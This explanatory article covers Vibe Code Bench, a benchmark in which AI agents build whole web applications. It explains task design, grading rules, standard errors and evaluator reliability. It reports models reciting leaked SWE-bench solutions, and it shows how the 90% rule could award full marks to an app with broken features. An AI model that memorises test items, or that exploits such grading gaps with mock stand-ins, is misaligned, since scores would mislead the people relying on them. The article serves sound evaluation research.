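# Benchmarks of building whole web applications with AI, and how fast scores on them rise

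## What is tested when a model builds a whole application?

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers, used to compare models. The best-known programming benchmarks consist of small tasks, such as writing one function or repairing one fault. Newer ones require a whole web application. The model receives a plain-English description of the application, works alone for up to several hours and submits a complete program, which testers then run and use as a customer would. The best-documented example is Vibe Code Bench, a set of 100 such descriptions that the San Francisco company Vals AI released in November 2025. Tran, Nashold and colleagues (2026) describe its design in *Vibe Code Bench*. Scores on it have risen quickly, from 24.6% for OpenAI's GPT-5.1 to 93.8% for the leading model on 11 November 2026.

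### One post, from the browser to the database

A web application is a program that people use through a web browser, and its parts usually run on at least two machines. One application described in the benchmark is Zeeter, a small social network whose members publish posts of up to 280 characters. In one test, a new member signs up, publishes "Gardening update #zeeterpost" from the home page, and then looks for the post in the shared feed and on their own public profile.

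The browser first requests a page. The page usually refers to other files for styling and program code, which the browser fetches with separate requests, according to *Client-server overview* in MDN's reference for web developers. The front end is everything that then runs in the browser, such as the text boxes, the buttons and the code that reacts to a click.

Signing up needs more than a front end, because the account has to remain available later and on other people's computers. The browser sends the new member's name, email address and password to a server, a machine that answers requests from many browsers. Code on the server, called the back end, creates the account and records it in a database. According to an open textbook from eCampusOntario, creating an account on a web application always involves code on the server.

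When the member publishes the post, the browser sends the server the text and a token that proves who is logged in. The server checks the token and the length of the text, adds a record to the database and reports success, and the front end redraws the feed. Opening the profile sends another request, and the server looks up every post by that member. A program that displayed the new post without saving it might pass a check of the feed, but the post would be missing after the page reloaded.

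The application also has to run somewhere other than the programmer's computer. Deploying it means installing its parts where users can reach them and giving each part the addresses and keys it needs to connect to the others. One wrong setting can leave the user with a blank page, even if the code is good. Some applications also take payments or send email through outside services.

Some faults in a whole application have much greater consequences than others. Tran and colleagues print ten tests for Zeeter, and every one of them includes a sign-up, so a broken sign-up form makes all ten fail, while a broken option to sort posts by popularity makes only one fail.

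### Vibe coding and its users

The benchmark takes its name from "vibe coding", a phrase that Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, coined in a post on X in February 2025. Karpathy described telling a model what to build, accepting its changes unread and pasting error messages back in until the program mostly worked, with the aim of being able to "forget that the code even exists". Fortune (2025) reported that the phrase quickly became a Silicon Valley buzzword, and explained it as a way for people who cannot code to make apps and websites by writing prompts.

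People soon began to use "vibe coding" for any programming done with AI. Within weeks, the programmer Simon Willison objected in *Not all AI-assisted programming is vibe coding (but vibe coding rocks)* (2025), which reserves the term for building software with a language model without reviewing the code. *Vibe Coding* (2026), an entry on the software engineer Martin Fowler's website, makes the same distinction. It uses "agentic programming" for the work of a professional who lets a model write all the code but still reads it and cares about its structure.

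Under the narrow meaning, the user never looks at the code and so needs no skill in programming. In *Behind the Scenes of Vibe Code Bench*, Krishnan (2025) gives this as the reason for building the benchmark, and estimates that fewer than 0.5% of people can code, while nearly everyone can write or speak a language that a capable model understands. Existing benchmarks mostly measured how well AI assists engineers. Unlike an engineer, a person who cannot program can't find a fault by reading the code or fix it by hand. They can judge the application only by what happens on the screen, which is what Vibe Code Bench tests.

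Vibe Code Bench is more demanding than the vibe coding Karpathy described in two ways. Karpathy went back and forth with the model, whereas the benchmark gives the model one description and doesn't let it ask questions. Karpathy was also talking about throwaway weekend projects, while 45 of the benchmark's 100 applications are products that someone starting a business might build and 31 are internal tools for companies. Willison and *Vibe Coding* both advise beginners to stay with low-stakes software, partly because code that nobody has read can leak private data.

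### Three sizes of programming task

The smallest of the three is a single function. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) introduced HumanEval, a set of 164 Python programming problems. Each problem gives the model a function's name and a short description, often with examples, and the model writes the rest. In one problem, the function must add up the odd numbers in even positions of a list. For the list 5, 8, 7, 1 the answer is 12, because programmers count positions from zero, which puts 5 and 7 in even positions. Unit tests, an average of 7.7 per problem, determine whether the function works. These are short programs that call the function with chosen inputs and compare the output with the right answer.

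The usual measure is pass@1, the fraction of a model's attempts at a problem that pass all the tests. The benchmark score is the average of this fraction over all problems. OpenAI's Codex model scored 28.8%. On the odd-numbers problem, about one attempt in six succeeded.

*SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) tests the repair of existing software, using 2,294 problems from 12 public Python projects. For each problem, the model receives the project's code and a user's report of a fault or request for a feature. The code averages 438,000 lines in about 3,000 files, and the human programmers' solutions changed about 33 lines on average. The project's tests then check that the model's change works and has broken nothing else.

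Anthropic's Claude 2 did best, resolving 1.96% of the problems. Finding the code to change was part of the difficulty. When Jimenez and colleagues gave Claude 2 the files that the human programmer had edited, its rate rose to 4.8%, and when they also removed most of the code around the edits, it rose to 5.9%.

A model that starts from an empty folder doesn't have to do this search, but it also has no existing code to guide it. It must decide how to divide the program, what the database should hold and how the parts will exchange information, and then keep to those decisions. Krishnan reports that an early choice of folder structure or ready-made components could cause errors much later. Better models adapted, while weaker ones let the errors accumulate or deleted everything and started again.

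A model builds a whole application by working as an agent. It acts in steps through tools such as a terminal, a file editor and a browser, and sees the result of each step before it takes the next. The software that supplies the model's tools, instructions and limits is called the harness. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out that any score for an agent measures the model and the harness together.

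A model's score can differ by several points depending on the harness it runs in. Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* lists results on 500 problems from SWE-bench that software engineers had checked for fairness. GPT-5.5 scored 82.6% in a bare harness that offers only a command line, and 76.4% in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool.

### Testing a program that does not exist yet

A unit test calls code by name, so the tester must know that name. In HumanEval, the task specifies the function's name. In SWE-bench, the project and most of its names already exist, but a test can still require a name that the model was not given. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a repair to a program called pylint. The tests load a function named get_annotation, which the problem description never mentions, so a correct repair that uses another name fails. OpenAI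 had engineers audit 138 problems that its o3 model did not reliably solve, and they found that 35.5% of these had tests that were too narrow in this way.

When a model builds an application from nothing, it chooses nearly every name itself. One model puts the sign-up form on its own page, while another opens it in a pop-up window. The button that publishes a post may read "Post" or "Publish", or show only a picture of a pen. Programmers who automate the testing of web pages often use selectors, which are fixed references to particular elements of a page. A selector written for one of these applications may not match anything in another. The addresses at which the server accepts requests also vary.

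The tester could remove the problem by dictating all these details in the plain-English description (from here on, the specification). But Krishnan saw that making the program more predictable in this way made the request less like anything a real user would write. Someone who wants a social network, for example, does not start by naming the address where the browser should send new posts.

To make its tests realistic, Vals AI wrote them as ordinary-language instructions that an AI agent carries out in a browser. The agent looks for the right button whatever its label, so the tests don't depend on specific names, but they are not as strictly repeatable as unit tests.

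Plain-language tests can still be unfair if they require something the specification doesn't mention. Anthropic gives an example from Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line work, in which a task could ask for a script without saying where to save it, while the tests checked for it in one particular place. Tran and colleagues required every tested feature to appear in the specification or follow from it in a way that would be clear to a qualified engineer.

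### Full marks and leaked answers

HumanEval was saturated within four years of its release, meaning that the leading systems scored so close to the maximum that the benchmark no longer separated them. *Web-Bench* (Xu, Mao and colleagues, 2025) reported in May 2025 that the best pass@1 on HumanEval had reached 99.4%, or all but one of its 164 problems, so even a much better system could have solved only one more. That score came from LLMDebugger, a debugging system running on OpenAI's o1, so it cannot be credited to the model alone.

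Scores on SWE-bench Verified are also close to the maximum. As of 1 September 2026, the top three models had scored 97.0%, 96.4% and 96.2%, with first and third place separated by four problems out of 500. Vals AI no longer runs the benchmark on new models.

A model can also score well by reproducing solutions from its training data. Contamination occurs when that data includes test tasks or close copies of them. Chen and colleagues wrote the HumanEval problems by hand to avoid this, because Codex had been trained on a large share of the public code on GitHub, which includes solutions to well-known programming puzzles. The SWE-bench problems come from public projects, and the human solutions are public too.

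OpenAI gave GPT-5.2 a fragment of one problem description, and the model reproduced the original fix. Google's Gemini 3 Flash recited details of a problem's description and solution when given only the problem's ID number. OpenAI compared this to students seeing the exam questions in advance.

OpenAI's reviewers judged that 82 of the 138 audited problems (59.4%) had flaws that made them extremely difficult or impossible to solve. A model that scores 97.0% fails 15 of the 500 problems, so it must pass at least 67 of those 82. Guessing may explain some of these passes, because programmers follow conventions and a strong model can often predict the name a programmer would have chosen. But guessing probably doesn't explain all 67, and OpenAI also found that models trained on a problem were more likely to solve it.

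Benchmark makers usually keep a group of tasks private, called a held-out test set, so that nobody can train or tune a model on them. Vibe Code Bench's published scores are based on a held-out set of 50 applications.

### Two models that looked alike

Early in 2026, Tran and colleagues compared two models to argue that the field needed a test of whole applications. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and MiniMax M2.5, from the Chinese company MiniMax, differed by 2.8 percentage points on SWE-bench. On Vibe Code Bench they differed by 42.7 points, with Opus 4.6 scoring 57.6% and MiniMax M2.5 scoring 14.9%. The standard errors, which give the expected size of the random error in each average, were 4.4 and 3.0 points respectively, so chance does not explain the gap.

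The smaller number depends on who ran the benchmark. *SWE-bench February 2026 leaderboard update* (Willison, 2026) reports a run by SWE-bench's own team in which MiniMax M2.5 led Opus 4.6 by 75.8% to 75.6%. In Vals AI's run, a version of Opus 4.6 with extended reasoning led by four points. The two models look nearly equal on any of these results.

MiniMax M2.5 built its applications without usable images of the pages it was making, because the service through which Vals AI ran it did not support them. This may have lowered its score, but it cannot fully explain the pattern, because Gemini 3 Flash did not have this limitation and shows the same pattern. Gemini 3 Flash also scored 75.8% in the run that Willison reported, slightly above Opus 4.6, but reached 20.2% on Vibe Code Bench.

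It is less clear why these models scored so close together on SWE-bench. If 82 of the 500 problems in the Verified set were nearly impossible to solve fairly, the practical ceiling in early 2026 was about 84%, and leaked solutions may have lifted the weaker models towards it. It may also be that the models were about equally good at repairs and that building requires other abilities, such as planning a structure or noticing that a login page they just wrote does not work. The comparison fits both explanations. Someone who chose a model from the SWE-bench table in February 2026 to build an application from scratch could have ended up with one that passed a quarter as many tests as the model next to it in the table.

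## How does Vibe Code Bench set the task and compute a score?

Tran and colleagues print one task in full, which is to build a social network called Zeeter. The model receives a request of about a page in plain English, along with much longer technical instructions. After the model submits its program, an AI agent tries ten sequences of user actions in it. The model's score on Zeeter is the share of the ten that succeed, and its score on the benchmark is the average over 50 applications.

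### The request

The Zeeter specification describes two kinds of user. Guests can read public profiles and posts. Members can also publish posts, like and comment on them, and follow other members, and they have a notifications page. Members sign up with a username, password and email address, which they don't have to confirm. Posts contain only text, up to 280 characters, and members can edit and delete only their own. The feed has a search and can be shown in "Newest" or "Trending" order. A user must be able to do everything important within one browser session.

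The specification doesn't cover databases, page addresses or button labels. It also doesn't define "Trending" or what should happen when someone types a 281st character. The model has no way to get clarification, so it has to infer what a user would probably expect.

Krishnan describes these requests as longer than the quick prompts people type into vibe-coding products, but much shorter than the requirements document a company would write for its programmers. The aim was to make them clear enough that several developers, working separately, could each build an application that passes every test. The requests have headings such as "User Roles" and "Primary User Flows", and are tidier than what most people without technical training would write.

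### GPT-5's drafts and the human edits

Vals AI took ideas for the applications from consumer apps, start-up proposals, consulting firms' case studies and common business needs. GPT-5 then drafted a specification and a set of workflows for each idea. A workflow is a test of the application that consists of a sequence of user actions and expected results. Its individual actions and checks are called substeps, such as "Publish the post" or "Verify the post appears in the feed".

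Two product managers then edited each task using a shared rubric and accepted, changed or rejected every test. Before Vals AI froze the tasks, product managers checked each workflow line by line to make sure the specification covered everything in it. A language model searched for problems they had missed, such as steps that nobody can perform in a browser or workflows that interfere with each other, and people fixed what it found.

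The finished benchmark has 100 specifications with 6 to 23 workflows each, for a total of 964 workflows and 10,131 substeps. The benchmark's web page, Vals AI's *Vibe Code Bench v1.1.1*, gives a range of 20 to 60 tests per specification, but the average is fewer than ten workflows, so the paper's range of 6 to 23 must be right.

Half of the specifications, with 491 workflows, form a public set that developers can use to try out their models. The other half, with 473 workflows, is the held-out test set. Both halves contain the same three kinds of application in similar proportions. The 45 founders' products, such as a service for finding and reserving parking, often have a simple email login. The 31 company tools, such as a system for approving purchases, often have several kinds of user with different permissions. The other 24 applications are for personal use, such as a habit tracker, and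 most need no login.

The company tools were the hardest. The 16 models that Tran and colleagues tested averaged 43.0% on the personal applications, 29.9% on the founders' products and 18.6% on the company tools.

### Inside the workspace

Each model works in a modified version of OpenHands, an open-source harness for programming agents. OpenHands already included a browser and ran each agent in a container, a closed-off environment that holds a program and everything it needs to run. The model can install software, start servers and run any command inside its container. It has 22 tools, but models make about 95% of their calls to five of them: the terminal, the file editor, the browser and two database tools.

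Vals AI also provides three services that real applications often depend on. Supabase supplies the database, the user accounts and the storage for files such as profile pictures. Stripe, a payments company, has a test mode that accepts a fake card number and moves no money. MailHog catches all outgoing email and displays it on a web page, so nothing reaches a real inbox. The model finds the addresses and keys for these services in a settings file, but it has to connect the services to its program itself.

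Zeeter needs only Supabase. Of the 100 applications, 28 also need email or payments, and 13 of these need both. Tran and colleagues included these applications because leaving them out would make models look readier for real work than they are. On the test set, the average score across models was 34.2% for applications that needed neither service and 13.5% for those that needed both.

The payment tasks are somewhat easier than real payment work, however. Tran and colleagues say they included them partly because webhooks, the messages that a service such as Stripe sends to a program some time after an event, are difficult to handle. But the instructions to the models recommend a simpler method without webhooks, in which the program checks the payment's status with Stripe when the customer returns to the site.

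The application runs in containers nested inside the model's own container. The model can therefore start the application with the same command that the testers will use, and Vals AI can store the finished program and restart it months later.

### What Vals AI dictates and what it leaves open

Krishnan describes three ways the team tried to test applications without dictating the names and addresses in their code. In the first, a language model read the finished code and wrote unit tests to suit it. In the second, a model wrote scripts for Playwright, a tool that controls a browser through code. The third was the AI agent in a browser, which covered the features well and agreed closely with human testers, so Vals AI dropped the other two. It had ruled out human testers for regular use because they are too slow and expensive.

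Product managers approved the agent's test instructions in advance, and the agent follows the same instructions for every model instead of making up its own plan. Each model's version of Zeeter therefore goes through the same ten workflows, although the clicks needed to complete them differ.

Vals AI specifies whatever it needs to start the application. The model must build the front end with React and Vite, two widely used tools for making web pages, and use Supabase for the data. It must also supply a Docker Compose file, which lists the parts of the application so that one command can start them all. Vals AI fixes the name of the main part and the port the application uses. Tran and colleagues found that when models chose their own tools, the applications varied too much to test consistently in large numbers.

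Vals AI put these demands in the technical instructions and left the specification in the user's language, because a user who can't program wouldn't ask for React. Commercial vibe-coding products also add instructions to a customer's request, and Vals AI drew on suggestions from one of them, Lovable, when writing its own. The instructions tie every score to one set of web technologies, and Tran and colleagues warn that the results may not carry over to others.

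### The system prompt

The technical instructions form the system prompt, the text that a model receives with each request. It is many times longer than the Zeeter specification, and much of it concerns testing. The model must build and start the application, open it in the browser, take screenshots and fix what doesn't work. It must also treat every error as its own responsibility. The prompt especially emphasizes the login, which many tests depend on.

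The prompt also forbids mocks, which are stand-ins that imitate a service. For example, a shop's payment button could look right on the screen but always report success without contacting a payment system. The model must make a real call to Stripe's test mode and send real messages to MailHog. Vals AI warns that it will reject submissions containing phrases such as "fake payment".

Some of the instructions have no direct effect on the score. A long passage on design covers colors, spacing and fonts, and includes the line "Beautiful designs are your top priority". The model must also write two short manuals, one for programmers and one for users. Tran and colleagues didn't score visual design or code quality, so following these instructions carefully takes time but doesn't raise the score unless it also makes the application easier to operate.

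Krishnan's team developed the prompt by repeatedly running several models on a few specifications, looking at where they failed and adding instructions. Some models had set up their chosen tools incorrectly, and others had submitted programs without checking that they would start. The team also wrote a small practice application that used every service in the simplest possible way, and considered the prompt good enough once all the leading models could build it. Krishnan reasoned that any points a model lost after that would be due to the model itself.

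This makes the comparison between models fairer, but the scores are for models that had a good deal of expert help. Someone who gave a model only the Zeeter specification, without the warnings about settings files and start-up commands, would probably get a worse result.

### Five hours of work

Every model has up to five hours for each application. Vals AI at first set two limits, five hours or 1,000 turns, where a turn is one step of the agent. Alex Gu of MIT, a co-author of the paper, suggested choosing one. Krishnan had favored counting turns, because a time limit penalizes models that think for longer or run on slow servers. The team chose time because some commercial agents don't reveal how many turns they take, and because hours allow a comparison with human programmers. The web page still mentions the 1,000-turn limit, but the paper gives only the five-hour limit.

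Some models scored zero because they were still adding features when they reached the time limit and had not prepared the program to start. Vals AI now warns the model when 30 minutes remain. GPT-5 also sometimes wasted its five hours waiting for a command that never finishes.

Most models stop long before the time limit. GPT-5.3-Codex, which scored highest in the paper, took an average of 76 minutes per application. The slowest of the 16 models, GLM-5 from the Chinese company Z.ai, took an average of 224 minutes.

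### From the start command to a pass or a fail

Testing begins with the start command. If the application doesn't become reachable in the browser, all its workflows fail and it scores zero.

If the application does start, an AI agent called the evaluator operates it in a fresh browser session for each workflow, with no memory of earlier sessions. The evaluator consists of a language model and Browser Use, a program that lets the model click, type and look at the page. Tran and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4.5 because, of the four models they compared, its marks agreed best with those of human testers.

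Each workflow uses its own account names, so a post left behind by one test doesn't affect the next. Some workflows need two accounts. To test the follow feature, for example, the evaluator signs up as one member, writes a post, and signs out. The evaluator then signs up as a second member, follows the first, and signs in again as the first member to look for a notification.

The evaluator marks every substep as passed or failed. It may take at most 100 actions per workflow, or about nine per substep in an average workflow of the test set. If it runs out of time or stops without returning its marks, the workflow counts as failed. Under the paper's rules, a fault in the evaluator could therefore lower the model's score.

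A workflow passed if at least 90% of its substeps passed. Tran and colleagues chose this threshold to forgive small errors without crediting a feature that mostly failed. Krishnan adds that the team took the figure from the rate at which human testers agreed with each other.

The score for the application is the share of its workflows that pass. If Vals AI used the share of substeps instead, a serious fault would barely lower the score. For example, if search in Zeeter didn't work, and four of the seven substeps in the search workflow failed, Zeeter would still pass 76 of its 80 substeps, or 95%. Under the workflow count, it passes nine out of ten, or 90%.

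### The 90% rule on Zeeter

The rule is stricter for shorter workflows. One failure in a workflow of six substeps leaves 83%, which is too low to pass. A workflow needs at least ten substeps to pass with one failure.

| Workflow | Substeps | Failures allowed under the 90% rule |
|---|---|---|
| Sign up and set up a profile | 6 | 0 |
| Update the profile | 6 | 0 |
| Publish a post | 6 | 0 |
| Edit and delete a post | 8 | 0 |
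| Browse as a guest | 9 | 0 |
| Follow a member | 11 | 1 |
| Like, comment and get notifications | 11 | 1 |
| Sort by Newest and Trending | 10 | 1 |
| Search by keyword and hashtag | 7 | 0 |
| Enforce the 280-character limit | 6 | 0 |

Under this rule, it doesn't matter which substep fails. In each of the three longer workflows, the last substep is the only check of an important feature. The workflow for following users ends with a check for a notification about the new follower, and the one for likes and comments ends with a check for notifications about both. The sorting workflow ends with a check that a post with a like ranks above a newer post without one. A version of Zeeter with an always-empty notifications page and a "Trending" button that does nothing would fail only these three substeps, so it would still pass all ten workflows and score 100%.

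Much smaller faults can make a short workflow fail. The test of the character limit requires a message telling the user that the post is too long. Some websites instead stop accepting text at the 280th character, which satisfies the specification but would probably fail the check, and with it the workflow. The workflow for updating a profile requires a confirmation that the changes were saved. The specification doesn't mention one, although the system prompt calls for feedback to the user after every operation. A Zeeter that lacked only these two messages would score 80%, 20 points less than the one without working notifications.

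Zeeter's workflows average eight substeps. The average in the test set is almost eleven, so a typical workflow there could pass with one failed substep.

### The average and its standard error

A model's score is the average of its results on the 50 applications in the test set. If a₁ is the percentage of workflows passed in the first application, a₂ in the second and so on, the score is

ā = (a₁ + a₂ + … + a₅₀) / 50

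Every application has the same weight, regardless of how many workflows it has. Passing one more workflow therefore adds 0.33 points to the score in an application with 6 workflows, 0.2 points in one with 10, such as Zeeter, and 0.09 points in one with 23.

Fifty applications are a small sample of everything that people might ask for, and another fifty would have given a somewhat different average. The standard error estimates the size of this difference:

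SE = s / √50

Here s is the standard deviation, which measures how far the results for single applications typically are from their average. To calculate it, one squares the 50 distances from the average, adds them up, divides by 49 and takes the square root. Since √50 is about 7.1, the standard error is about a seventh of s.

GPT-5.3-Codex scored 61.8% with a standard error of 4.7 points. Its scores on individual applications therefore had a standard deviation of about 33 points, so the quality of its work varied a great deal. The usual 95% interval, about two standard errors on either side, runs from roughly 53% to 71%.

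At the bottom of the table, Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning scored 1.20% with a standard error of 1.20%. The two numbers can be equal only if just one of the 50 applications scored above zero. That application must have scored 60%, because 60 divided by 50 is 1.2.

Some differences between models are small relative to their standard errors. Claude Opus 4.6 came second in the paper with 57.6%, 4.2 points behind GPT-5.3-Codex. If the two averages were independent, the standard error of the difference would be √(4.71² + 4.37²), or 6.4 points, which is larger than the difference.

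The averages aren't independent, because both models built the same 50 applications and some of these are hard for every model. A more precise method takes the difference between the two models' scores on each application and averages the 50 differences. Vals AI's *Do Agent Teams Pay Off?* (2026) used this method to compare single agents with teams of agents. GPT-6 Sol, at medium reasoning, scored 7.3 points higher as a team than as a single agent, with a 95% interval from 2.3 to 12.4 points.

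These calculations don't account for systematic errors in the marking. For example, if the evaluator always misread a certain kind of menu, the standard error would not reflect it.

### Three versions of the benchmark

Vals AI has revised the benchmark twice since releasing it in November 2025. The first revision, version 1.1, came out on 24 February 2026. It clarified the specifications for logins and for some features that the tests checked. The tests now named the email address to use in each workflow and gave better instructions for dummy payments. The evaluator got sample files to upload and new tools for awkward page elements such as date pickers, and it became better at waiting for slow actions. Vals AI then had all the models rebuild everything, so scores from version 1.0 are not comparable with later ones. GPT-5.1's 24.6%, the 61.8% in the paper and the 93.8% of 11 November 2026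 are all version 1.1 scores.

Version 1.1.1, released on 23 November 2026, changed only the grading. A workflow now passes only if every substep succeeds. Under this rule, the score of the Zeeter app with the empty notifications page would fall from 100% to 70%.

A stricter rule makes scores more sensitive to evaluator errors. Suppose the evaluator wrongly fails one working substep in 50, at random. Under the 90% rule, a flawless workflow with 11 substeps would pass 98% of the time, because one failed substep is allowed. Under the new rule, it would pass only 80% of the time. A flawless Zeeter would average about 90% under the old rule and 85% under the new one.

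Vals AI therefore added a second judge, a model that reviews every failed check against the screenshots and the record of the evaluator's actions. The failure counts only if this evidence supports it. Vals AI describes no such review for passed checks, so the second judge cannot correct a wrong pass. The company also switched the evaluator to a newer, faster model and repaired or removed test steps that were impossible or ambiguous.

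For this version, Vals AI regraded the applications the models had already built, so the changes in score come from the grading alone. All scores fell, which Vals AI attributes to the stricter rule. The second judge and the repaired tests should have raised scores, so the rule alone probably lowered them by more than the overall drop. On 3 December 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 led with 83.5%, ten points below the top score of 11 November.

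### The cost of testing

In November 2025, testing one application cost $10 to $20, according to Krishnan, or $500 to $1,000 for a model's 50 applications. That was often more than the application had cost to build. At the time, Claude Sonnet 4.5 used $6.66 of computing per application, and GPT-5 used $1.53.

Most of this money paid for the evaluator's model. Tran and colleagues put the price at $1.48 per workflow with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the evaluator, which comes to about $14 for an average application in the test set. GPT-5.2 would have cost 9 cents per workflow, or less than a dollar per application, but its marks rarely matched those of human testers.

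Version 1.1.1 cut the price to about $2 per application. Meanwhile, the most expensive builds have come to cost more. In Vals AI's October 2026 comparison, the average cost of building an application ranged from $1.22 for a single GPT-6 Sol agent at medium effort to $122 for a team of Claude Opus 5.5 agents at maximum effort. The team typically worked for almost three hours.

Cheaper testing also makes it easier to change the rules. Grading all the applications from the 53 models on the 3 December list once costs about $5,300 at the new price. It would have cost between $26,500 and $53,000 at the old one.

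## How far can the AI that tests the applications be trusted?

Every score on Vibe Code Bench depends on the evaluator's marks. Tran and colleagues compared these marks with human testers' marks, and ran the evaluator repeatedly on unchanged applications to see whether its marks stayed the same. The results support using Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the evaluator for the applications that models built in early 2026. It is less clear how well Sonnet 4.5 judges better applications, or whether it favors applications built by other Claude models.

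### Three people and four models

Tran and colleagues chose six specifications of varying difficulty and took three applications for each, built by Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The 18 applications had 1,401 substeps to mark. Two people from a pool of three tested each application by hand, after practicing on a sample question. They saw only what a user would see, and didn't know which model had built the application or how anyone else had marked it. Four models also tested every application once, using the evaluator's browser software.

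The comparison uses raw agreement, the share of substeps that two testers marked the same way. The three pairs of people agreed on 88.6%, 91.4% and 93.6% of the substeps they had both marked. Claude Sonnet 4.5 agreed with people on 86.4%, Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 86.3%, Gemini 3.1 Pro on 84.7% and GPT-5.2 on 36.1%. The difference between Sonnet 4.5 and Sonnet 4.6 is about three marks in 2,800.

Some of the disagreement comes from human error. Krishnan reports that the evaluator was often more persistent than people when looking for a feature, and correctly passed checks that a person had marked as failed. When two people mark a substep differently, at least one of them is wrong, so the human testers must have erred on at least 3% to 6% of substeps on average. If they erred on 5%, the evaluator must still have erred on at least 8%.

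Nobody checked who was right when the evaluator and people disagreed, so the evaluator's true error rate is unknown. Tran and colleagues also don't report in how many of these cases the evaluator gave a pass. Wrong passes raise a model's score and wrong failures lower it, so the 86.4% figure is compatible with scores that are too high, too low or about right.

### Agreement by chance

Two testers can agree often without looking carefully. If each passes 90% of substeps at random, both will pass 81% and both will fail 1%, so they will agree on 82%. In general, if one tester passes a share p of the substeps and the other a share q, their expected agreement by chance is

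Pₑ = pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)

Statisticians often correct for this with Cohen's kappa, where Pₒ is the agreement they observed:

κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

Kappa is 0 when testers agree no more than chance would predict and 1 when they agree on everything. Tran and colleagues published neither kappa nor the share of substeps that each tester passed. If people and Sonnet 4.5 each passed half of the substeps, an agreement of 86.4% would give a kappa of 0.73. If each passed 90%, kappa would be only 0.24, and the evaluator would agree with people little more often than chance would predict. A pass rate that high is unlikely, because the three models that built the applications scored only 32% to 54% on the full benchmark.

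GPT-5.2's result is a clue to the actual pass rate. A tester who tossed a coin for every substep would agree with any other tester about half the time, whatever the other tester's pass rate. GPT-5.2's agreement rate was 14 percentage points below that on more than a thousand substeps. That gap is too large to be chance, so its marks must have been systematically wrong.

Tran and colleagues give no reason, but the numbers would make sense if GPT-5.2 had marked nearly every substep as failed. It would then agree with another tester almost only where that tester also recorded a failure, so its agreement with each tester would roughly equal that tester's failure rate. Those rates would be 36.0% for Sonnet 4.5, 33.1% for Sonnet 4.6, 38.8% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 36.1% for people. They are close together, as expected from testers who mostly agree. If GPT-5.2 had tested well but swapped "pass" and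 "fail", its agreement with people would have been closer to 14%.

GPT-5.2 cost three times as much as Sonnet 4.6 when building applications, but only a sixteenth as much per workflow when testing them. This also suggests that it may have stopped early on most workflows without returning its marks, so that those workflows counted as failed. If so, the fault could lie in how GPT-5.2 worked with the browser software, and the results would be weak evidence about its judgment.

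If this explanation is right, people passed about 64% of the substeps, and chance agreement was about 54%. Kappa would then be about 0.70 between Sonnet 4.5 and people, and between 0.75 and 0.86 among people. The evaluator would be somewhat less reliable than a second human tester, but far better than chance.

### Building again and testing again

To find out how much a score depends on luck, Tran and colleagues had the same three models each build applications from six specifications, five times from scratch. The evaluator tested each of these 90 builds once. It also tested one unchanged build of each model's six applications five times, for another 90 tests.

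| Model that built the applications | Average score, five new builds | Average score, same builds tested five times |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 19.4% ± 3.5 | 37.6% ± 1.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 51.6% ± 4.0 | 51.3% ± 1.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 47.7% ± 5.0 | 45.7% ± 3.0 |

The figures after the ± signs are standard errors. When sources of random variation are independent, their squared errors add up, so Tran and colleagues compared those. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the squared errors are 12.0 for building and 1.0 for testing, so building accounts for 92.5% of the total. The share was 92.1% for GPT-5.2 and 73.5% for Sonnet 4.6.

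These shares are slightly too high. The evaluator tested every new build, so the first column already includes the evaluator's own variation. Subtracting that variation leaves 92% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 91% for GPT-5.2 and 64% for Sonnet 4.6.

Scores vary more when a model rebuilds an application than when the evaluator retests the same one, because the model makes different choices each time and one bad choice can ruin an application. If the login works in one build and not in the next, nearly every workflow may change from pass to fail. With only six applications, one going from 0% to 100% raises the average by almost 17 points. When the evaluator repeats a test, the program and instructions stay the same, and a mistake by the evaluator usually affects only one workflow.

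Gemini 3.1 Pro's two averages show the danger of judging a model by one set of builds. The builds that the team kept scored 37.6%, almost twice the average for new builds. Testing the kept builds five times made their score precise, but it was still a misleading measure of the model. Gemini 3.1 Pro was 14 points behind GPT-5.2 on the kept builds and 32 points behind on the new ones.

A score on the full benchmark depends less on luck because it averages 50 applications. The paper doesn't specify whether the standard errors in the table come from the five repetitions. If they do, a new run of all 50 applications would typically move these models' scores by three or four points. The standard errors in the published ranking already include this variation. GPT-5.2 and Sonnet 4.6, which scored 53.5% and 51.5% there, could easily swap ranks in another run.

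The repeated tests show that the evaluator is consistent, but not that it is right, because an evaluator that marked every substep as failed would also give the same score each time.

### How well AI agents find faults

Agreement counts passes and failures alike, but testing is mainly meant to find faults. Precision and recall measure this better. Precision is the share of reported faults that are real, and recall is the share of real faults that the tester reports. Tran and colleagues give neither, but researchers outside Vals AI have measured both for other AI testers.

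*WebTestBench* (Kong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used the commercial product Lovable to build 100 web applications. People wrote and carried out 1,750 checks on them, of which 1,302 passed and 448 failed. Some checks covered rules that the instructions only implied, such as that two users can't book the same meeting room at the same time. AI agents then had to write and carry out their own checks on the same applications. All ten models scored below 30% on F1, a measure that combines precision and recall.

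Part of the problem was that the agents' lists covered only 60% to 66% of the human checks. The evaluator in Vibe Code Bench avoids this because Vals AI supplies its tests. Kong and colleagues also gave some of the agents the human checklist, which makes the comparison fairer. Even then, Sonnet 4.5 found only 47.4% of the faults, and 39% of the faults it reported were false alarms.

These rates imply that Sonnet 4.5 agreed with people on roughly 79% of all 1,750 checks. A tester that passed every check without opening the application would have agreed on 74%. A tester can therefore agree with people on most checks and still miss half of the faults. Kong and colleagues found that agents tended to pass a check when they saw no clear evidence of a fault, and that they also mistook slow-loading pages for broken ones.

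Vals AI's evaluator in Vibe Code Bench probably does better than this. It sees the screen and can take up to 100 actions on a single workflow. Kong and colleagues' agents read the underlying structure of the page and couldn't use screenshots, and Sonnet 4.5 performed only about 35 browser operations per application in the main experiment. Vals AI's evaluator found about 81% of the faults in the agreement study, assuming that people marked about 36% of the substeps as failed and that the evaluator wrongly passed as many substeps as it wrongly failed.

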